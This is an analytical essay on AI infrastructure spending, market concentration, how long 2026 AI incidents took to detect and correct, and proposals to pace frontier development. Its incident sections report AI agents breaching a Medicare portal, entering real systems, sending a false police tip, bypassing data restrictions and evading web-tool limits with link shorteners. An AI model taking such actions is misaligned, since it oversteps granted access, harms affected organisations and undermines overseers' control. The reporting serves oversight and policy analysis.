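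The worry has continued in 2026. In February Pichai named computing capacity as perhaps his top concern, according to Fortune (2026). The investment commentator Heffernan (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated* that staying out of AI is the greater danger. Governments express a similar fear about other countries. The White House presented its July 2025 AI plan as a way to win a race, and earlier that year Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future.

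Some people also count building too much as an error. In December 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said there was "no way" the industry would earn a return on its plans. He calculated that $8 trillion of spending would require about $800 billion of profit a year just to cover interest, according to Crosley (2025), in *IBM CEO*. Bloomberg reported that Meta's shares fell sharply after Zuckerberg's comments. AI companies have a stronger reason to avoid overbuilding than electricity utilities had, because shareholders can sell when they think a company is building too much, whereas most utility customers had to keep paying for the utility's mistakes.

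### Which parts of the circle exist in AI

IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* reports that developers have announced or planned 509 gigawatts of data centre capacity, but that a Brookings analysis assumes they will complete only about 183 by 2032. Yet the forecasts that companies act on may have been too low so far. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta had repeatedly built for what it thought was an aggressive assumption and then found that it could use more.

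There is also good evidence that suppliers create some of their own demand. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in AI developers and helped companies finance data centres filled with its chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure* concludes that this reinforced demand for Nvidia's products. Sirois (2026), in *The AI Supercycle Isn't Slowing Down*, puts Nvidia's financing commitments at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that even its chief executive calls them circular. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a startup that spends $8 billion of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales rise by $8 billion even if the startup has gained no customers. It is unclear how long this will last, because IEEE ComSoc reports that Nvidia may invest more selectively after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

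Companies also add AI to products that people already use. Meta (2026) reported that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram, and that people use its AI assistant more in WhatsApp than anywhere else. Few Instagram users probably asked for this processing, but it still uses computing power. Zuckerberg had already said that Meta could use any spare computing power to improve recommendations and advertising. Such uses may be worth the money, as electric heaters were to the people who bought them, but they also make the next data centre look necessary.

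The evidence for price cuts is weaker. Alphabet cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78 percent during 2025, according to The National CIO Review's *Alphabet and Meta Tie AI Development Closer to Revenue Growth*. But this doesn't show that it cut prices, and computing was scarce at the time, whereas sellers in the hedging circle cut prices to get rid of a surplus.

For now, AI companies are short of computing capacity. Pichai said in early 2026 that Alphabet's cloud revenue would have been higher with enough capacity, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026). In July Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing for much more than it had paid. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's revenue from products built on its generative AI models had grown by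 nearly 800 percent in a year. The research firm Dell'Oro concluded that the open question is now delivery rather than demand, according to IEEE ComSoc.

In Collingridge's example of a hedging circle, capacity comes first and customers adjust to it. Many of today's AI customers are already waiting for capacity, which is strong evidence against treating the whole build-out as a hedging circle.

Signed orders are weaker evidence about demand in the 2030s, because some of the largest customers are AI developers who are also buying ahead of demand. According to Morin (2026), OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $627 billion in signed but undelivered business, or roughly $280 billion. OpenAI can pay that only if its own sales or investors provide the money. CoStar also calls Google's cloud backlog a limited guide to AI demand, since it includes other services. Under Brookings'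 assumptions, the new infrastructure would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn a 10 percent return.

A better test will come if supply catches up with demand. If owners then leave chips idle or cancel orders, demand was independent of supply and the forecasts were wrong. If they instead fill their data centers by cutting prices and finding less valuable work for the chips, the capacity they built as a hedge will have created the demand used to justify it.

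### Measuring what is left to fall back on

Whether or not the demand is real, an observer can measure how many alternatives remain. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 if one company has the whole market and 0.1 if ten companies have equal shares. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

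Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta account for about 78 percent of what the eleven largest cloud and infrastructure companies will spend in 2026, according to estimates in The Daily Star's *How Big Tech’s $630b AI splurge will fall short*. If the four spent equal amounts, and the other seven also spent equal amounts, H would be

4 × 0.194² + 7 × 0.032² = 0.16

This is equivalent to a market split among about six companies of equal size. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18, so spending on AI infrastructure is just below that threshold. The true figure is a little higher because the companies' budgets differ.

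But six companies that build the same kind of data centre are not six different ways of doing things. Andy Stirling, one of the two reviewers of Collingridge's work cited above, treats diversity as a combination of variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of options, balance is how evenly people use them, and disparity is how different they are from one another. The Herfindahl index covers only variety and balance. In its simplest form, Stirling's measure is

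D = 2 × the sum, over every pair of options, of (share of one × share of the other × disparity between them)

Disparity runs from 0 for options that are alike to 1 for options that are completely different. If every pair of options has a disparity of 1, D equals 1 − H.

The measure is less objective than it looks because someone has to judge the disparities between options. Judging them is easier if the observer first names the mistake or failure people might need to escape. A pair of options then scores 1 if one would still work when the other did not, and 0 if they would fail together.

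Suppose four suppliers have 70, 15, 5 and 10 percent of the market for AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make the chips for the first three, and a Chinese factory makes them for the fourth. All four suppliers' chips run large neural networks. The last column of the table shows what happens if the second supplier takes 20 percentage points of market share from the leader.

| What people need to escape | Diversity now | Diversity after the leader loses share |
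|---|---|---|
| Failure of one supplier | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Loss of the Taiwanese factories | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A mistake common to large neural networks | 0 | 0 |

A competition authority would see a large improvement. Someone worried about the factories or about neural networks would see none.

### Concentration in chips, models and research

The real market resembles this example in some ways. S&P Global (2026) says that Nvidia and AMD dominate AI chips and that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate models, but that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are developing their own chips and models. Microsoft began using its second-generation Maia chip in January 2026. Their own chips make the cloud companies less dependent on Nvidia. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only seller of the machines that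 print the finest patterns on chips.

A replacement for large neural networks would have to come from research, and researchers have reasons to stay with the methods they know. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. Reviewers trained in one method are sceptical of papers that use another. Doctoral students spend years mastering existing tools, and funders ask for early results that a new approach cannot yet provide. Stirling (2018) writes that established interests can leave promising alternatives without enough support.

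Hardware reinforces the main path. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that some research ideas win because they suit the chips and software already available, not because they are better. An approach that runs badly on Nvidia's chips looks slow and expensive in experiments, so few people develop it, and chipmakers have no reason to design hardware for it.

Mabrok's argument is conceptual and includes no count of AI papers or grants. An earlier study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020), measured the range of topics in AI papers and found that diversity had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less diverse than university research and more influential, and companies specialised in methods that need a lot of data and computing. The study predates ChatGPT, and comparable measurements for later years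 are hard to find. An observer could produce them by applying Stirling's measure to grants, papers and computing time each year. Computing time would probably be the most concentrated, because a small team can write a paper about an unusual method but cannot afford to test it at full scale.

Concentrating on one approach may also be the right response to its success. Large neural networks have improved quickly at a wide range of tasks, and money spread evenly over every alternative would mostly go to worse approaches. Addressing Collingridge's concern requires only enough people and equipment to expand another approach if the main one fails, which is much less than an even spread.

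### Why competitors make similar choices

Competition can reduce the variety of methods that laboratories try. Suppose ten laboratories can each spend next year's budget either on the established method, which will keep them level with their rivals, or on a new one with a 10 percent chance of working. A laboratory that tries a new method has a 90 percent chance of falling behind and losing customers, staff and investors. All ten therefore choose the established method, and nobody finds an alternative. If three of them tried different new methods, the chance that at least one worked would be 27 percent. If all ten did, it would be 65 percent.

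A large enough reward could make it worthwhile for a single laboratory to gamble on an alternative. But competitors in AI often catch up within months, so the laboratory might keep its lead only briefly. Genus and Stirling point out that rivals may also stop looking for alternatives once they see a technology as central to the future.

AI companies could specialise in different products and still build them all with the same method. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that the company that is best at a particular capability will probably get much of the value from it, and that he doubted any one company would be best at all of them. One company may therefore lead in programming and another in video, which would give customers more choice of products.

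Rivalry between countries has sometimes kept an alternative method alive. Mabrok describes how Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed in 1894 that circulating air explains how wings produce lift. Leading scientists at Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester was an outsider. German researchers, working in a more practical tradition, developed a similar theory that worked well enough to design aircraft, and the British eventually adopted it. Mabrok uses the case to show how politics and war direct science. The case also suggests that a useful theory of flight might have taken longer to develop if the Cambridge school had been the only one.

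China is the closest modern equivalent. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best Nvidia chips. The limits gave Chinese developers a strong reason to find methods that need less computing, and brought the Chinese company Huawei more customers for its Ascend chips. How good an alternative this is depends on what people want to avoid.

Many users who lost an American supplier could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, since the best are only months behind American ones. If the Taiwanese factories stopped work, Huawei's chips would help, because Chinese factories make them and Huawei supplies its own software. But they would help China first. Huawei has had to link hundreds of weaker chips to compete with Nvidia's systems, and could not quickly supply the rest of the world as well.

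If large neural networks themselves were the mistake, Chinese models would offer little protection, because they would probably share the same flaw. Their developers use the same basic design and similar training methods as American developers, and may have trained some models on the output of American ones. Rivalry could make the flaw harder to correct, since each government would fear that if it stopped building these models, the other would continue.

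In the Huawei case, Chinese companies accepted weaker chips and higher electricity use to keep an alternative because they could not rely on American supplies. Companies and governments face no comparable pressure to maintain a different method of building AI, so anyone who wants one as a fallback will probably have to pay for it separately.

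## How long it has taken to detect and correct AI mistakes

The earlier example of response time used invented figures, but published dates allow some real measurements from 2026, when several AI systems did things their operators had not intended. In most of these cases, people took much longer to find the mistake than to stop it.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case began before dawn on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament. The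 model was still in training and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, after a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

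The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. On Monday they began securing the portal and testing whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and he made it public at the United Nations on 23 September.

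OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and Services Australia took 5 days to confirm the flaw. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. That is a common reason for delay, but the flaw remained in the portal during the investigation, and someone with worse intentions could have found it.

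### Five cases compared

| Case, 2026 | Event | Detected | Disclosed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters a real computer system during a test | January | August | 9 September | Better containment and monitoring, by 31 August |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | To the agency 10 September, to the public 23 September | Work on securing the portal, from 14 September |
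| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About two months later | To the police 7 October | No live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations, October |
| Claude takes other unintended actions on real websites | Various dates | By early October | 9 October | The same suspension |
| Waymo's driverless cars enter a closed stretch of freeway | By 11 November | At the scene | By 11 November | California bars the cars from freeways, 11 November |

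Eighty-one days passed between an Anthropic AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder and the notice to police. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the date of the tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of the notice. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police website had marked the tip as spam and that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter probably prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant the police had no reason to ask who had sent the tip.

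Two days after telling the police, Anthropic described four kinds of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

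These cases are a poor sample of AI mistakes because they include only mistakes that someone found and disclosed, and most did little harm. Recent cases also make detection look faster than it is, because a mistake from June 2026 that takes a year to find cannot appear in the table yet. A more harmful incident might get a quicker response, since its victims would be more likely to notice, but the company responsible would also have more to lose by admitting it.

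### Why detection took so long

In the cases from training and testing, the AI companies already had the evidence in their own records. OpenAI searched its records because of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic searched its own after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real companies' systems. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed at the time, according to GovTech.

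Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

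At a hypothetical ten cents each, Claude's 9.2 million reviews would have cost about $920,000. That is little for a company that trains frontier models, so much of the delay probably came from not looking rather than from the expense. Companies that scan their records continuously should find similar mistakes within days. But they can find only mistakes that show up in the records, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

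A developer can detect a tendency in its models before it detects the incidents that tendency helps cause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, so it knew about part of the problem before it found the incidents but had not corrected it.

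AI companies may not be unusually slow to report what they find. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about 29 days after recording it. An Australian audit found that Services Australia itself took 50 or more days after becoming aware of a data breach to report it to the privacy regulator in 117 of 165 cases, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is rough because the audit covered breaches of personal information, which an agency may need time to assess. But it suggests that part of the delay is common to large organisations and would remain even if AI were easier to monitor.

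Mistakes by Waymo's cars were much easier to detect. Several cars entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). A police officer can see a car break a rule and read its operator's name on it, whereas an agent that sends requests to a website looks much like any other visitor.

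### Fast remedies and what they cost

An American government order in June showed how quickly a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. On 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 immediately, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers the same day, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* (2026). Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that the models stayed off the market for twenty days.

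The company carried out this order in less than a day, but it also cut off American customers, whom the order did not cover. It would not have had to do this if it could have reliably told which users were covered. Being able to switch something off quickly therefore helps keep the control cost low, but so does being able to switch off only the part at fault.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it changed |
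|---|---|---|
| Securing the Medicare portal | Staff time, a taskforce and a government review | One website |
| Suspending live internet access | Less realistic evaluations | One company's internal testing |
| Pausing some training after the July reports | Several weeks of work on unreleased models | One company's development schedule |
| Barring Waymo from California's freeways | Lost rides and longer journeys | One company's service |

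California's remedy for Waymo was narrower. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In Collingridge's terms, the unit size was small, because the state could stop one kind of driving without closing the whole service.

The ban could still reduce safety. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, so some passengers who switch to human-driven cars may be at greater risk. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, however, and is an uncertain guide to freeways. The ban also did not fix the fault. This was Waymo's second national pause on freeway rides in 2026, so ending a pause does not always mean the problem is fixed. Stopping the cars took days at most, but the full response time runs until Waymo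 has software that handles closures properly.

Suspending internet access in evaluations was quick and easy for Anthropic, but it makes the evaluations less informative. An agent that behaves well on a simulated internet might behave differently on the real one, where customers will use it. Some mistakes that no longer occur in testing may therefore appear later, among customers.

The most expensive remedy was a pause in training. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents that it and the UK institute reported in July and August, and was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Neither company was stopping development, as Axios points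 out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### One product or the course of AI

None of these corrections changed the course of AI. The closest to a common change was in how organisations test agents. In the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had intended in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests until then but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Two organisations therefore restricted the same practice within about two months, without a law requiring it.

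The Australian prime minister's department examined the Medicare breach in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. It plans to make companies report AI breaches and to create a regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting, and contains no rule or start date. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

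The response ratio is each of these delays divided by METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. In the table, each delay starts at the breach on 19 June. The table also shows how much the length of task that AI can complete would increase over each delay if that rate holds.

| Response to the Medicare breach | Months | Response ratio | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia confirms the flaw, 15 September | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
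| Earliest possible date for a 2027 law, 1 January | 6.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| A law that takes effect a year after the breach | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |

The ratio in the first row matters little, because a flaw in a website does not depend on how capable the newest AI is. The ratio matters more for a law, because officials who write a reporting rule in response to an agent that broke into one portal may have to apply it to agents that can work unsupervised for ten times as long.

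### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both states count the deadline from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it happens.

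Applying these deadlines to the Medicare breach shows how much time they could have saved.

| When OpenAI reports the breach | Days after finding it | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Actual date | 29 | 83 |
| California's deadline | 15 | 69 |
| New York's deadline | 3 | 57 |
| Immediately | 0 | 54 |

New York's deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, but about two thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. In the January case, Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident, so a reporting deadline would have made even less difference. Deadlines could also discourage detection, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to search its old records unless the law also requires it to.

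The two laws would probably not have applied to these cases. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the main exception covers models that deceive their developer in ways that raise the risk of a catastrophe, so a false tip that lands in a spam folder does not qualify. The reports also go to state officials, who would then have had to tell Services Australia. For mistakes like these, it would be more useful to have a duty to warn the affected organisation and a contact address that someone checks more than once a day.

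### Anthropic's delay to its next model

All the remedies so far followed a mistake. A developer can also slow down beforehand to allow more time to find mistakes before they matter. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

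The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group uses a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. They simulate progress with and without a policy and compare the dates on which AI reaches a given level of ability. Because they are unsure how fast AI will progress, they repeat the comparison under a wide range of assumptions and report the median. The group also uses this model in *How to pace the US frontier* to compare possible government limits on AI research.

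The result is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas on smaller models, with help from the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned since November. What Anthropic loses is the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. A simple formula, much cruder than the group's model, shows the effect:

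Days lost = length of the delay × extra research speed from the new model

If the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does, a 42-day delay loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. If it would make research 50 percent faster, the loss is 21 days. The estimate therefore depends on each model being only a modestly better research assistant than the last, and on small experiments being a good substitute for large training runs. If Anthropic can learn some things only by training at full scale, it will lose more time. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low.

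Even a perfect estimate of this kind would leave out the main purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could make the next model harder to steal, or help staff notice sooner when it does something it shouldn't, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But if a competitor would reach those capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic alone might not postpone them at all.

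Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. If Anthropic keeps doing this, Lifland expects it to have more effect than the six-week delay. In the group's model, the median delay is about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found a delay of 37 days for superintelligence.

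A short wait that applies to every new model can add up to more than a single longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if research stopped during each one, but the simulated delay is less than half of that because researchers carry on with the previous model. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk.

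Investors do not seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. Other news may have contributed, and investors may have concluded, as the forecasters did, that Anthropic would lose very little time.

A 14-day wait helps more with correction when people find mistakes quickly. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before. At the rate assumed in the earlier example of open weights, people would find 15 percent of a new model's serious flaws in 14 days and half in 60 days, the shortest wait that Amodei proposes for a law. If better monitoring let them find half of the remaining flaws each week, they would find 75 percent in 14 days.

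## Which paths for AI keep the ability to change course

Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay are small adjustments to one way of building AI, in which a few companies train ever larger models. Governments could require checks between model generations, or agree with one another to stop. Developers could publish their weights or build many smaller systems. The table compares these five paths, using measurements from earlier sections where they apply.

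| Path | Capital at stake | Lead time | Dependence | Alternatives left | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid scaling by a few firms | Very high: five companies have promised over $3 trillion | About two years for a campus, longer for power lines | Rising, as firms redesign work around a few suppliers' models | Few: most models share a basic design and a source of chips | Hours to withdraw a model, years to change what companies build |
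| Scaling with required checks | Nearly as high: companies build the same sites | The same, plus two or three months between models | Rises a little more slowly | Few, because the method stays the same | Shorter if checks find faults before wide use |
| Wide release of open weights | Small for each user, large for the developer | Hours to adopt a model | Low on any one supplier, still high on AI | Many suppliers and versions, one basic method | Days for a willing user, but nobody can complete a recall |
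| Many smaller or specialised systems | Small for each system | Weeks or months | Spread over many systems with one job each | Most, if the systems use different methods | Short for one system, long for a fault they share |
| International halt or cap | High at first, because existing sites may stand idle | Probably years to negotiate | Stops rising for new models, remains for old ones | Skills and other methods survive for longer | More time to find faults, but a treaty may be slow to change |

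Required checks mainly improve the last column. Companies would still sign the same leases and chip contracts, so a government that later decided there were too many data centres would find them just as hard to close.

Specialised systems do best on Collingridge's signs. A hospital that uses one model to read scans and another to schedule operations can replace the first without changing the second. But many products that look specialised are the same general model with different instructions. If eight of the hospital's ten systems run on one company's model, a flaw in that model affects all eight. Separate systems also cost more to maintain, because the hospital needs a contract and a set of tests for each.

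A halt would give people the most time to find faults, but it gets more expensive while governments negotiate, because companies keep signing contracts. Training runs can also jump in size when a halt ends. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, the first run after a two-year halt could be four times as large as the last one before it. A slowly rising cap on the size of training runs would avoid that jump, though negotiators would have to agree on a schedule.

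Several groups want to stop anyway. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. A moratorium on new data centres would be a national version of a pause. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the idea was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. A moratorium would waste the least money at sites where construction hasn't started.

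### Easy to regulate or easy to abandon

A few large AI sites are easy to regulate but expensive to stop. Abandoning any one small, dispersed system costs little, but nobody can recall them all.

| | Ten large sites | 100,000 small owners |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by each owner | $20 billion | $20,000 |
| Total investment | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance that all stop, if each is 99.99% likely to | 99.9% | 0.005% |

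Stopping the small owners would waste a hundredth as much money as stopping the large ones, though some small owners would almost certainly carry on. The large owners would resist more, since each has $20 billion to lose and can afford lawyers and lobbyists. But there are only ten of them, so inspectors can visit every site and a court can order every company to comply.

OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes a similar conflict in terms of power. It rejects both a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others and one in which a single company or an oligopoly controls the economy. OpenAI would have a lot of power in the second world, so its opposition to that world is more credible if it also accepts outside limits on itself.

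Companies disagree about where to strike the balance. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open weights. In a statement, Anthropic warned that people could misuse open-weight models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but added that it had never called for a ban.

Whether it is safer to publish a model or keep it on a few servers depends on the mistake that might need correcting. If one remaining copy could help someone cause a disaster, it is safer to keep the model on a few servers. If the danger is that one company gains too much control over everyone else, publishing the model offers protection because many people can hold copies. Developers could therefore publish most models and withhold those with the most dangerous abilities, but this works only if tests can identify those abilities before release.

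### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This resembles what economists call option value, since society would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Limiting the request in this way also made the letter easier to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination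 to pace automated research* points out that the signatories do not agree with one another.

The tools would have to solve a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a joint slowdown, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Experts told Nolan that companies therefore want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

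Some Republican leaders replied that the companies could act on their own. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said AI companies were responsible for making their products safe, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told the companies to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission.

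Some evidence supports Sacks. Anthropic paused some training in the summer, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. No law required either pause. But Anthropic's lasted only weeks, and a longer one would give rivals more time to catch up. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break competition law. Saunders wrote that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that the House was about to vote instead on who should pay for data centres' power equipment.

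The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also want the companies to coordinate. In a September statement, they described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei's November essay outlines what a federal law could require. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, an arrangement Parekh compares to bank supervision.

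If the new model was much more capable than earlier ones, the company would then wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, though it could still sell the model during that time. The delay is meant to give people time to understand each model before it builds its successor. The government could also block a release, or even a training run inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

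This power goes further than Anthropic's draft bill from October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web (October 2026). Parekh describes the new version as close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the 60 to 90 day wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two months. It delays AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the wait a good first step but wants a longer one. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one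 large advance into many small ones. For example, ten updates that each raise a score by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what the government should measure. Amodei prefers thresholds for what a model can do, because a company that makes its model safer can then move ahead. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to count, whereas a capability threshold depends on tests that a model may pass or fail for the wrong reasons. But a computing limit could idle chips that companies have already promised to buy. Parekh notes that it would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. Amodei's choice is therefore easier for the industry to accept, but does less to slow the growth of its purchase commitments.

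OpenAI made a vaguer proposal on the same day. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future* supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) objects that limits which keep "evolving" amount to no limits. According to Parekh, OpenAI does not specify a government role, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

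*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that large companies with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small custom models that businesses use cannot.

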